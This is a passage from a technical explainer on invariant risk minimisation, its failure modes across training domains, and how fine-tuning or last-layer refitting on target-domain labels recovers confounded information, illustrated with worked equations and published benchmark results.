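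These results don't apply directly to IRM, because its condition concerns $P_e(Y\mid F)$, the distribution of the outcome given the features, and leaves $P_e(F)$ free to vary. Either kind of invariance can hold without the other. In the worked example, the inputs $X$ and $Z$ have the same joint distribution at $a=2$ and $a=-2$, but a high $Z$ predicts a high outcome in one domain and a low outcome in the other. If instead the mean of $X$ differed between domains, $X$ would still satisfy IRM's condition, since $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]=X$ would hold in every domain.

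When outcome rates differ between domains, $P_e(F)$ and $P_e(Y\mid F)$ can't both be the same in every domain, because $P_e(Y)$ would then be the same too. IRM is not subject to the lower bound because it allows its predictor to predict pneumonia more often at a hospital where more patients have the relevant features.

Differences in outcome rates can still affect IRM. As with the lung shadow at Mount Sinai and the NIH, a real sign of disease can fail IRM's invariance condition just because the disease is more common at one hospital.

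## How invariant risk minimisation works and why it often misses its aim

In the worked example, the equations show which predictor is invariant. In practice the equations are unknown, so a method has to find the invariant predictor from data, and IRM often fails to. IRM therefore loses accuracy for two reasons. Every invariant predictor leaves out the confounded information, and IRM often returns a predictor that either is not invariant or is invariant but predicts poorly. A better method could reduce only the second loss.

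### From selecting variables to learning features

IRM grew out of invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016. To find variables that predict the outcome in the same way in every domain, their method fits a regression on each subset of the measured variables and tests whether the errors have the same distribution in all domains. In the worked example, $X$ passes this test because the error $Y-X$ is $U$, whose distribution never changes. $X$ and $Z$ together fail because the best regression on both leaves an error variance of 0.5 at $a=1$ and 0.2 at $a=2$.

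Arjovsky and colleagues saw several obstacles to using this method in modern machine learning. It needs variables that could plausibly be causes, which individual pixels are not. It covers only linear models. The number of subsets of variables to test doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give more than a million subsets. The test also rejects a real cause if the outcome is noisier in one domain than in another.

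IRM learns a representation instead of selecting variables. It also relaxes the test for invariance, so the errors may differ between domains as long as the same classifier, applied to that representation, is the best one in each.

### The objective and its practical form

The ideal version of IRM is an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}.$$

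Here $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the set of training domains, $\Phi$ is the representation and $w$ is the classifier on top of it. The constraint allows only representations for which one classifier is optimal in every training domain, and minimising the sum selects the most accurate of those. The problem is hard to solve because every change to $\Phi$ changes the best classifier in each domain, so those classifiers have to be found again.

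Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty that a neural network can be trained to minimise, and which grows as $w$ gets further from optimal in each domain. The obvious penalty is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for that domain, but it can be largest right next to the solution that training is supposed to find. Suppose that the representation in the worked example consists of $X$ and a scaled-down proxy $sZ$. The best classifier undoes the scaling, so at $a=1$ and $s=0.01$ it puts a weight of 50 on $sZ$. As $s$ shrinks further, this weight keeps growing, and so does the penalty. At $s=0$ the proxy is gone and the penalty drops to zero.

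They avoided this by measuring how far $w$ is from satisfying the equations that define the best classifier. For squared error these are $\mathbb{E}^e[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w=\mathbb{E}^e[\Phi Y]$, and the difference between the two sides changes smoothly with $s$.

One loophole remained. Dividing the representation by 1,000 and multiplying the classifier by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same but divides the penalty by a million. Arjovsky and colleagues closed it by fixing the classifier in advance. They proved that for linear predictors it can be the single number 1, in which case the representation outputs the prediction itself. The result is IRMv1:

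$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The gradient is nonzero when multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in domain $e$. The predictor is then not optimal in that domain and incurs a penalty. For squared error and a prediction $F$, the gradient is $2\,\mathbb{E}^e[F(F-Y)]$, which is zero when a regression of the outcome on the prediction, without an intercept, has a slope of 1.

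In the worked example, pooled ERM on $a=1$, $a=2$ and $a=3$ gave the predictor $X+\tfrac{6}{17}Z$. Its gradients in the three domains are $-0.21$, $-0.17$ and $0.37$, so scaling its predictions up would reduce the error in the first two domains, and scaling them down would reduce it in the third. The gradients add up to zero because ERM has already found the best scale for the pooled data. The predictor $X$ has a gradient of zero in every domain.

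The penalty weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off in IRMv1 between low training error and small gradients. At $\lambda=0$, IRMv1 is ordinary ERM, and as $\lambda$ grows, it comes closer to requiring every gradient to be zero.

### Coloured MNIST

To test IRMv1 on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built a problem in which ERM was bound to fail. They started from MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and gave the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1. They then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a digit's shape predicts the label with at most 75% accuracy. Finally, they coloured each image red or green to match its label, but gave the opposite colour to 20% of images in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

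Colour is therefore an unstable feature that predicts better than shape in training and reverses in the test. The average accuracies over ten runs were as follows, with two theoretical limits added for comparison:

| Predictor | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |
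| Best possible from colour alone | 85% | 10% |

No predictor can average more than 85% on new images from the training domains, so ERM's 87.4% probably includes some memorised training labels. Ignoring colour lowers the limit by 10 percentage points, to 75%, whatever the method. The model trained on greyscale images, which has no colour information, comes close to this lower limit. IRMv1 fell 6 points short of that model in the test domain and nearly 3 points short in training, a further loss due to the method.

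Even the 66.9% depended on using the test domain to choose settings. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept those with the best minimum accuracy over the training and test domains, which is oracle selection. They did not tune ERM this way. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared error and 100 random settings for each method. IRMv1 still had a much lower test error than ERM overall. But the model they chose using only the training domains did notably worse on the test domain than predicting zero, the midpoint between the two labels, for every image.

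### Too few training domains

IRM can fail even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, because an unstable feature can look stable in a small number of domains. Suppose that the training data in the worked example come only from $a=1$ and $a=2$. A prediction $F=cX+bZ$ has a gradient of zero in domain $a$ when

$$c^2+b^2(1+a^2)=c+ab.$$

The predictor $X$, with $c=1$ and $b=0$, satisfies this for every $a$. Subtracting the equation for $a=1$ from the one for $a=2$ leaves $3b^2=b$, so $b$ can also be $1/3$. The larger solution for $c$ is then about 1.10. The predictor $1.10X+0.33Z$ gives $X$ slightly too much weight and $Z$ too little, but these errors offset each other, so the slope is 1 in both domains. Because all variables are normal with mean zero, a slope of 1 also means that $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid F]=F$, so the predictor satisfies the full IRM condition as well as the gradient version.

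This predictor has a mean training error of 0.40, compared with 1 for $X$ alone, so IRM selects it. Its error at $a=-2$ is 2.90. ERM trained on the same two domains has a mean training error of 0.36 and an error of 3.63 at $a=-2$, so IRM removes only a small part of that error. Adding the domain $a=3$ rules the predictor out, because the left side of the equation is then 2.32 and the right side is 2.10. Only $b=0$ satisfies all three equations.

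Which domains are available matters as much as how many there are. With $a=-1$ and $a=2$, two domains are enough, because the equations have no solution that uses $Z$. One hospital where the proxy's link reverses is more useful here than several where it only varies in strength.

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues gave a condition under which invariance in the training domains carries over to all domains. It requires $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different training domains, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. That is three domains for two inputs and one feature, and 1,090 domains for 1,000 inputs and ten features. The researchers called the result pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments.

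Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold for a classification problem. In their model, the inputs are a linear mixture of two groups of normally distributed features whose averages depend on the label. The stable features relate to the label in the same way in every domain. The $d_e$ unstable features have averages and variance that depend on the domain. If there are more than $d_e$ training domains, IRM's solution uses only the stable features, apart from degenerate cases. If there are $d_e$ or fewer, some predictor that uses unstable features satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower training error, so IRM selects it.

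The reason resembles the coincidence in the worked example. With as many unstable features as domains, one can weight the features so that their weighted sum has the same best coefficient in every training domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor built only on unstable features can satisfy the condition and have a lower error than the stable predictor in every training domain where that sum predicts the label strongly enough. However, their threshold for the number of domains is specific to their model. In the worked example, the two domains $a=1$ and $a=2$ were not enough even though there was only one unstable input.

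"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" also considers non-linear representations. It constructs a predictor that uses only the stable features for inputs that resemble the training data, and all features for other inputs. Very few training examples are unusual enough to trigger the use of all features, so the penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently distant domain, nearly all examples trigger it, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the correlation between the unstable features and the label also reverses strongly enough there, the predictor gets nearly every case wrong. This proves that a predictor that fails in new domains can score almost as well on the IRMv1 objective as one that uses only stable features. It does not show that training a network would produce the failing predictor, and on Coloured MNIST, with only two training domains, training often did not.

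The obvious remedy is to collect more domains, or more varied ones, though Kamath and colleagues show that two can be enough. If the inputs and outcomes take only finitely many values, and their probabilities depend on the domain through a suitably smooth formula, then almost any two domains reveal all the predictors that are invariant in the full sense. Finitely many inputs can be grouped into features in only finitely many ways, so a predictor is unlikely to appear invariant across the training domains by coincidence. With continuous inputs, as in the worked example, the weights can be adjusted until such a coincidence occurs. Kamath and colleagues' guarantee for continuous inputs requires a continuous range of training domains, which no real data set has.

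### What the gradient penalty overlooks

The full IRM condition requires the average outcome to be the same in every domain for every value $h$ of the features. IRMv1 checks only one number per domain, a gradient. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether predictors that aren't invariant could pass this weaker check, and Kamath and colleagues found that they can, even in a problem with two binary inputs.

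Their problem is a simplified Coloured MNIST. The outcome is $+1$ or $-1$. One input, the shape, disagrees with it in 10% of cases in every domain. The other, the colour, disagrees in 20% of cases in one training domain and 25% in the other. In the test domain it disagrees in 90%. Shape is now the better predictor everywhere, so the problem should be easier than the original. With unlimited data, the errors (half the mean squared error) are:

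| Predictor | Training, colour wrong in 20% | Training, colour wrong in 25% | Test, colour wrong in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Zero gradient only | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The predictor that satisfies only the gradient condition relies on colour more than ERM does. It predicts 0.96 when shape and colour both point to $+1$, and 0.29 when shape points to $+1$ and colour to $-1$. In the first group, the average outcome is about 0.95 in one training domain and 0.93 in the other, so the predictions are slightly too high. In the second group, the averages are 0.38 and 0.50, so the predictions are too low. These errors cancel in the gradient in both domains, but the feature is not invariant because the same feature value corresponds to different average outcomes in the two domains.

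Kamath and colleagues show that adding more training domains doesn't solve this problem if colour is wrong in less than 28% of cases in each new domain. Training still selects the same predictor, however many such domains one adds. Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ steadily moves the solution from ERM to the predictor with the higher test error.

Neural networks trained with IRMv1 and ERM on a Coloured MNIST with these proportions had about the same test error. IRMv1 therefore lost the advantage it had on the original data set, and it did not do worse than ERM even though the theory predicts that it would. It was more clearly worse than ERM with a network that processes colour and shape separately, which is closer to the theoretical problem.

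Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a repair called IRMX, which adds a second penalty, VREx, on the variance of the error between training domains. This penalty favours the invariant predictor, whose error is 0.18 in both domains, over the unwanted one, whose errors are 0.15 and 0.17. Chen and colleagues prove that, for problems with two binary inputs like this one, a predictor meets the combined conditions if and only if it is invariant in the full sense.

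The repair depends on the invariant predictor having the same error in every environment, which invariance doesn't guarantee. If one hospital records diagnoses less reliably than the others, even a perfectly invariant predictor makes more mistakes on that hospital's data, and the new penalty penalises it for the difference.

Full IRM can also choose the worse predictor when errors vary between domains. Kamath and colleagues constructed a set of domains with two invariant predictors. One has an error of 0.47 in every domain, and the other's error varies between 0.455 and 0.50. If the second has the lower error in the training domains, IRM chooses it, although its worst-case error across all the domains is higher. The loss is small in this example, but it occurs even though every invariance is correctly identified.

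### Features that reveal the domain

The IRM condition compares domains only at feature values that occur in more than one of them. If a representation has no values in common across domains, the condition holds automatically.

The pneumonia data from the NIH and Mount Sinai show how easily this could happen, since a network could identify the hospital from the X-ray almost perfectly. A predictor could ignore the lungs and assign every patient the hospital's overall rate of pneumonia. Its predictions would match the average outcome at each hospital, so its IRMv1 gradient, and therefore its penalty, would be essentially zero at both. Ranking patients by hospital alone also worked well in the pooled data.

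Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a version of Coloured MNIST to provoke this failure. It uses three colours, and 90% of images in the first training domain have label 1, compared with 10% in the second. Images with label 1 are mostly green in the first domain and mostly blue in the second, while images with label 0 are mostly red in both. Green images therefore come mostly from the first domain, where most labels are 1, and red images come mostly from the second, where most are 0. A parameter $\rho$ between 0.5 and 1 sets how reliably the colours follow this scheme. The test domain has balanced classes and a different colour scheme.

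As a repair, they added a penalty on differences between domains in the distribution of the features among images with the same label. A representation that encodes the domain has very different distributions for such images, so it incurs a large penalty. They tried two ways of measuring the difference. The better one trains a second network to guess the domain from the features and the label, and trains the representation to make it fail. They chose models without using the test domain and reported these average test accuracies:

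| Method | $\rho=0.80$ | $\rho=0.85$ | $\rho=0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRMv1 | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Matching penalty without IRMv1 | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRMv1 with matching penalty | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Greyscale model | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

The combination recovered most of the loss at $\rho=0.80$ and more than half of it at $\rho=0.85$. At $\rho=0.90$ it gained nothing.

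However, the data set has a flaw that may partly explain IRM's poor scores. Guo and colleagues flip 25% of the labels and describe the link between shape and label as invariant. But if shape gave label 1 a probability of either 75% or 25% in every domain, between 25% and 75% of the images in each domain would have label 1. The shares in the training domains are 90% and 10%, so shape can't satisfy the IRM condition there either. The researchers also tried balancing the two classes within each training domain, which would remove the inconsistency, and IRM still did no better.

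When outcome rates differ between domains, the matching penalty conflicts with the IRM condition for any imperfect sign of disease, such as the lung shadow at Mount Sinai and the NIH. Arjovsky and colleagues had warned that this kind of matching fails when the distribution of the causal features changes, for example if one domain contains more images of the digit seven.

### Sampling error

The conditions so far concern exact probabilities, but a developer has only a sample from each domain. Sampling noise makes even an invariant relationship look slightly different across domains, so a strict constraint can rule out every useful predictor.

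Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this with three training domains in which shape indicates the wrong label in 25% of cases and colour does so in 10%, 20% and 30%. With these exact probabilities, the gradient condition leads to the invariant predictor. They then change each proportion by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might, so that shape is wrong in 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of cases. After this change, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfies the condition.

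IRMv1 with a moderate $\lambda$ allows such differences, but it also allows real ones. Kamath and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda$ at an appropriate rate as the sample grows, but they know of no principled way to choose $\lambda$ for a given data set.

In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) worked out how much data IRM needs when its constraint has a tolerance $\epsilon$. They considered problems in which the unstable features are effects of the outcome or, as in the worked example, share a hidden cause with it. If the relationships are linear or polynomial, IRM comes within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the ideal predictor and needs a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes 16 times as much data. ERM does not reach the ideal predictor however much data it has, because it keeps using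 the unstable features.

The guarantee also requires many domains. For a polynomial model of degree $p$ with $n$ inputs, the number needed grows as $n^p$, so a quadratic model needs 100 times as many domains for 100 inputs as for 10.

Ahuja and colleagues tested their theory on four versions of Coloured MNIST that differ in why colour predicts the label. In the first, which is the original, the label influences the colour. In the second, a hidden confounder influences both, and the third combines these two mechanisms. In the fourth, the way images are selected links colour to label, and the best prediction from the full input is the same in every domain. IRM did much better than ERM out of distribution in the first three versions, where ERM did badly regardless of the amount of data. Neither method was clearly better in the fourth, which agrees with their proof that both methods then have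 the same target predictor and need similar amounts of data.

Confounding alone therefore does not prevent IRM from working. IRM worked in these tests because the shape of the digit kept a stable relationship with the label. When the distribution of the hidden cause shifts, as in the earlier examples, there may be no feature with a stable relationship to the label.

### The conflict between error and penalty

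IRMv1 is also difficult to train, because a change to the network that lowers the training error often raises the penalty. If the penalty weight $\lambda$ is small, the network keeps the unstable features, but if it is large, the network may fail to learn useful stable ones. Chen and colleagues found that results on a modified Coloured MNIST depended heavily on both $\lambda$ and the number of rounds of ordinary training before the penalty starts.

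They analysed the conflict using the Pareto front, the set of solutions for which no other solution is at least as good on every objective and better on one. In the problem with two binary inputs, the invariant predictor isn't on this front, because the unwanted predictor also has a penalty of zero and has a lower error in both training domains. So no choice of $\lambda$ and no better optimiser can lead IRMv1 to the invariant predictor. Adding the variance penalty puts the invariant predictor back on the front.

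A second obstacle is that minimising a weighted sum of two objectives can reach only the points where the Pareto front is convex, whatever the weights.

The worked example shows this if we apply IRMv1 to all three training domains, $a=1$, $a=2$ and $a=3$. If the gradients must be exactly zero, these domains rule out every predictor that uses $Z$. But the predictor $1.13X+0.24Z$ has gradients no larger than 0.08 in size and a mean training error of 0.38. For a penalty weight just below 190, it minimises the IRMv1 objective, and its error at $a=-2$ is still 2.27. Just above 190, the minimum jumps to a predictor that is almost exactly $X$, with a mean training error of 0.98. No weight yields an intermediate predictor, such as one with a coefficient of 0.1 on $Z$.

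This also makes the choice of $\lambda$ sensitive to sampling error. With 1,000 examples per domain, the estimate of the largest of those gradients has a standard error of about 0.05, so one could barely distinguish the dangerous predictor from an invariant one.

Chen and colleagues designed an optimiser, PAIR, which adjusts the weights of the error and the penalties during training to look for a balanced point on the front. They report that it let IRMv1 with the variance penalty perform well on six data sets from WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. They also propose using both error and penalties to choose between trained models, which they say improved the selected models by up to 10% on three other data sets. PAIR addresses the conflict between the objectives, but it can't make up for missing training domains. If an unstable feature looks invariant in all the training domains,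 a predictor that uses it can have a low error and no penalty.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

The main theoretical objections to IRM date from 2020 to 2022. The text-classification test and the bike-sharing study described earlier, both from 2026, show that related problems persist. Other researchers have extended the idea behind IRM. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025), for example, applies it to learning features without labels.

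A recent theoretical paper addresses how to divide a data budget between domains. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, studies ERM rather than IRM and concludes that the number of examples needed per domain has the form

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{A}{E}+B,$$

where $E$ is the number of training domains, and $A$ and $B$ depend on the desired accuracy and on the model. Adding hospitals would then reduce the number of patients needed from each, but never below $B$.

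In the proof, Zheng wrongly assumes that one predictor fitted to the pooled data has an average training error no higher than that of separate predictors fitted to each domain. Its error is at least as high as theirs, because each separate predictor is by definition the best for its own domain.

The underlying bound also fails in a simple case. Suppose two hospitals have identical X-rays but opposite labels. Any single predictor is wrong half the time on average, while a separate predictor for each hospital can be perfect. Zheng's bound implies that this difference in error rate shrinks to zero as the number of patients grows, but it stays at one half.

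## How fine-tuning on the target domain uses confounded information

IRM has to infer from its training domains which relationships will hold in the target domain, whereas fine-tuning learns them from labelled target examples. If a hidden confounder makes an input informative about the label in the target domain, the fine-tuned model learns to rely on that input without identifying the confounder.

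### How the labels change the model

In the worked example at $a=-2$, a high value of the proxy $Z$ goes with a low outcome. If fine-tuning starts from the pooled ERM model, $X+\tfrac{6}{17}Z$, the model initially predicts about 0.71 more than $X$ for target cases with $Z=2$, but the outcomes average 0.8 less than $X$. Comparing the predictions with the target labels shows that they are too high by about 1.5 on average.

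Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, uses such errors to adjust the coefficients in small steps. Let $b$ be the coefficient on $Z$ and $\eta$ the step size. With half the squared error as the loss and plenty of target data, one step replaces $b$ by

$$b+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,(Y-X-bZ)\big]=b+\eta\,\big(a-(1+a^2)\,b\big).$$

At $a=-2$ the adjustment is zero only when $b=-0.4$. With $\eta=0.1$, each step halves the remaining distance to that value:

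| Steps | Coefficient on $Z$ | Error in the target domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.353 | 3.03 |
| 1 | −0.024 | 0.91 |
| 2 | −0.212 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −0.306 | 0.24 |
| Limit | −0.400 | 0.20 |

The coefficient on $X$ stays at 1 throughout, because the model's errors are uncorrelated with $X$.

Fine-tuning requires data on $X$, $Z$ and $Y$, but not on the hidden cause $U$. It estimates the target's $P(Y\mid X,Z)$ as a whole, without separating the outcome's mechanism from the distribution of $U$, the two components in the earlier formula for hidden confounding.

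Labelled data can't show whether $Z$ is a proxy or a cause, however many labels there are. If $Z$ acted directly on the outcome, with $Y=X-0.4Z$ plus independent noise of variance 0.2, the three observed variables would have the same joint distribution. The difference doesn't matter for prediction as long as $Z$ keeps arising in the same way. It would matter if a hospital used the model to choose a treatment, because changing who gets a portable scanner doesn't affect anyone's risk of pneumonia.

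### The number of labels

A real target data set is finite, and most models have many inputs that do not help. Suppose that the model receives 98 more inputs, all normally distributed and unrelated to the outcome, so that $p=100$. If a developer ignores the source model and fits a least-squares regression to $n$ target examples, its expected error on new target cases is

$$0.2\left(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\right)$$

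for $a=2$ and $a=-2$ alike, provided that $n$ is at least $p+2$. The factor 0.2 is the lowest possible error, and the fraction is the relative cost of estimating $p$ coefficients from a limited sample. This cost is enormous when $n$ is barely larger than $p$. With 102 labels, the expected error is 20.2.

The number of labels needed to outperform an existing model depends on how good that model is. The last column below gives this number for a developer who refits only the coefficient on $Z$ and keeps the other 99 at their correct values, so $p=1$ in the formula.

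| Target | Existing model | Its error | Labels to beat it, refitting everything | Labels to beat it, refitting only $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=-2$ | Pooled ERM | 3.03 | 109 | 3 |
| $a=-2$ or $a=2$ | Invariant predictor | 1 | 127 | 3 |
| $a=2$ | Pooled ERM | 0.21 | 1,908 | 21 |

At $a=2$ the ERM model is already close to the best possible predictor, so a regression trained from scratch needs nearly 2,000 labels to match it. These numbers are averages over many possible samples, and any one sample of three could give a bad coefficient.

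When there are more examples than input variables, least squares generally has a single solution, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point if it runs long enough. Starting from a good source model therefore helps only if something keeps the fine-tuned model close to it, such as stopping early, penalising changes or freezing some of the coefficients.

Staying close to the source model may not help much. With 200 labels at $a=2$, the full regression has an expected error of 0.40, and pooled ERM has 0.21. The best weighted average of their coefficients gives only 5% of the weight to the full regression and barely improves on ERM. The large improvements in the last column come from knowing which coefficient has changed.

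### When a few labels are enough

Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, analyse how a developer could find out what has changed. They study semi-supervised domain adaptation, in which the developer has plenty of labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and a few target labels. They describe each domain by a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable arises, and treat a distribution shift as a change to some of the equations. In their models the outcome influences the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

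Excess error is a predictor's error above that of the best linear predictor for the target. With $d$ inputs and only target data, no method can guarantee an excess error much below the order of $d/n$. Ha and Chen prove that the excess error can fall to the order of $r/n$ if the shift affects only $r$ dimensions and the other data reveal which ones. If the shift can be arbitrary, a few target labels aren't enough, even with unlimited source data and unlimited unlabelled target data.

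One of their cases is a hidden confounder with $r$ components that affects both the inputs and the outcome in the target domain. Their method for it has three steps:

1. Compare the covariances of the unlabelled inputs in the source and the target, and find the $r$ directions in which they differ.
2. Fit a regression to the source data that uses only the remaining directions.
3. Use the target labels to fit the $r$-dimensional correction that is still missing.

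The second step produces an invariant predictor, in the sense that its output has the same variance in both domains. The third step adds back the confounded information. The total error also includes terms that shrink as the amounts of source and unlabelled data grow, so the method needs a lot of both.

Ha and Chen tested this in simulations with 100 inputs, using 100 target labels for tuning and another 100 to choose settings. The table gives excess errors for two kinds of shift. The first comes from a hidden confounder with five components. In the second, the outcome's effect on the inputs varies between domains along four directions, and their invariant starting point uses features whose average for a given outcome is the same in every source domain.

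| Method | Hidden confounder | Changed effect of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on pooled source data | 145 | 5.68 |
| IRM | 63.1 | 1.44 |
| Invariant starting point, no target labels | 24.9 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary source regression, tuned with a penalty on changes | 1.07 | 1.95 |
| Invariant starting point, tuned in a few directions | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Regression on 2,000 or more target labels | 0.17 | 0.09 |

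Under hidden confounding, the invariant model used as the starting point for fine-tuning was hardly better than predicting the average outcome for every case. Predicting the average would have had an excess error of about 25, by a rough calculation from the simulation's settings. Nearly all the useful information was confounded, and fine-tuning on 100 labels from the target domain was enough to recover most of it.

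Methods like IRM are meant for shifts such as the changed effect of the outcome, and IRM did improve on pooled regression there. Invariance still helped once labels were available, since tuning from the invariant starting point gave a much lower error than tuning an ordinary source regression. Part of that gain comes from restricting the tuning to a few directions.

The study's comparison with ordinary regression on the 100 target labels is misleading. That regression had an excess error above 1,000, but regression is least stable when there are as many labels as input variables. Applied to the result with 2,000 labels, the formula above suggests an excess error of about 3 for a regression on all 200 available labels. The tuned model's excess error of 0.28 is still less than a tenth of that.

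The method also has to suit the shift. When Ha and Chen applied the method designed for changed outcome effects to the hidden-confounder case, its excess error was 54.6. They therefore propose fitting several candidates and choosing among them with a small labelled validation set, whose required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. This gave excess errors of 0.43 and 0.13 in the two simulations.

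In the worked example, the covariance comparison in the first step would find no difference, because moving from $a=2$ to $a=-2$ leaves every covariance among the inputs unchanged. Another of their methods would be more suitable, because it doesn't need unlabelled data and penalises the sum of the absolute changes in the coefficients. That penalty favours solutions in which few coefficients change, and here only the coefficient on $Z$ changes.

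On real data, the target labels accounted for more of the improvement than the starting point did. Ha and Chen predicted the setting of a light source in a laboratory device from ten other measurements, with 40 target labels for tuning and 40 for validation. In three tests, the tuned model suited to the shift had an error 6% to 20% below that of a regression on the 40 tuning labels alone. With so few inputs, a regression can already learn much from 40 labels. They also predicted the dry matter of mangoes from infrared spectra. For one held-out variety, the error was 1.27 for IRM, 0.65 for a regression on 60 target labels, and 0.62 for the best tuned model.

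### Refitting the last layer

A neural network computes features in its earlier layers and combines them, usually linearly, in its last layer. If the features include the stable signs and the proxies, fine-tuning on target labels only has to change the last layer's weights, as it did for $Z$ in the worked example.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested whether ordinary training produces such features. They trained image networks with ERM on several domains, froze the features, and refitted the last layer on labelled examples from those domains and the test domain, holding out separate examples for testing. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 percentage points higher than with the best existing methods for unseen domains. It was usually close to that of a whole network trained on all the domains, though on a few domains the gap was about 5 points. Refitting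 the last layer of a pretrained network not trained with ERM on these domains did not reliably work as well.

Rosenfeld and colleagues infer that a small amount of target data would be enough to refit the last layer, but that depends on restricting the fit. They used a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features before its last layer, so an unrestricted least-squares fit to target data alone would need more than 2,049 labels for the formula above to give a finite expected error.

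Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure for the opposite purpose, to stop a network from relying on an unstable feature. The images in Waterbirds, one of their data sets, show land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and the rarest combination of bird and background appears in only 56.

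A network trained on these images was 73.8% accurate on the combination where it did worst. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst accuracy rose to 93.7%. The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. Even a network trained only on matching images, which scored 38.4% on the worst combination, reached 94% with grey backgrounds.

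Kirichenko and colleagues then discarded the last layer and fitted a new one to a small data set with equal numbers of each combination. To cope with having fewer examples than features, they used a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They did the same for three other data sets:

| Data set | Outcome | Unstable feature | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
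| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Whether a sentence contradicts another | Negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Social groups mentioned | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it estimates accuracy in a domain with the same mix of groups. On all four data sets, the original model's average is 0.7 to 4.9 points higher than that of the model with the new last layer. This gap measures the accuracy-invariance trade-off on one set of features, although some of it may arise because the new last layer was trained on far fewer examples.

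Whether refitting makes a model more or less invariant depends entirely on the data. In the worked example, refitting the coefficient on $Z$ with equal amounts of data from $a=2$ and $a=-2$ gives 0, while using the same algorithm and features with data from $a=-2$ alone gives −0.4. Similarly, refitting the last layer of the Waterbirds network on balanced data removes its reliance on the background, but refitting it on photographs from a region where nearly all water birds appear on water would restore that reliance and make the network more accurate in that region.

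Refitting the last layer can't add features the network lacks. Image networks tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of such a network on images with altered textures, the share of its decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on such images followed shape in 81.4% of cases.

*How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) examines pretrained networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations. Tuning only the last layer and the normalisation settings, 0.05% of all weights, was no better than training a new network from scratch. Freezing the pretrained weights and adding small trainable modules worked much better. In one test with new geometries, modules equal to 5% of the network's weights gave an error of 0.0412, compared with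 0.0387 for full fine-tuning. This comparison used a single draw of the data.

### Choosing which layers to tune

The best layer to tune should depend on what has changed. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a large source data set and then tuned one block of layers at a time on a small labelled target set. For blurred or otherwise corrupted images, tuning the first block worked best, beating full fine-tuning by almost 3 points on average on one data set. When the target contained different kinds of the same objects, tuning a middle block worked best. When the relationship between features and labels changed, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, tuning the last layer worked best.

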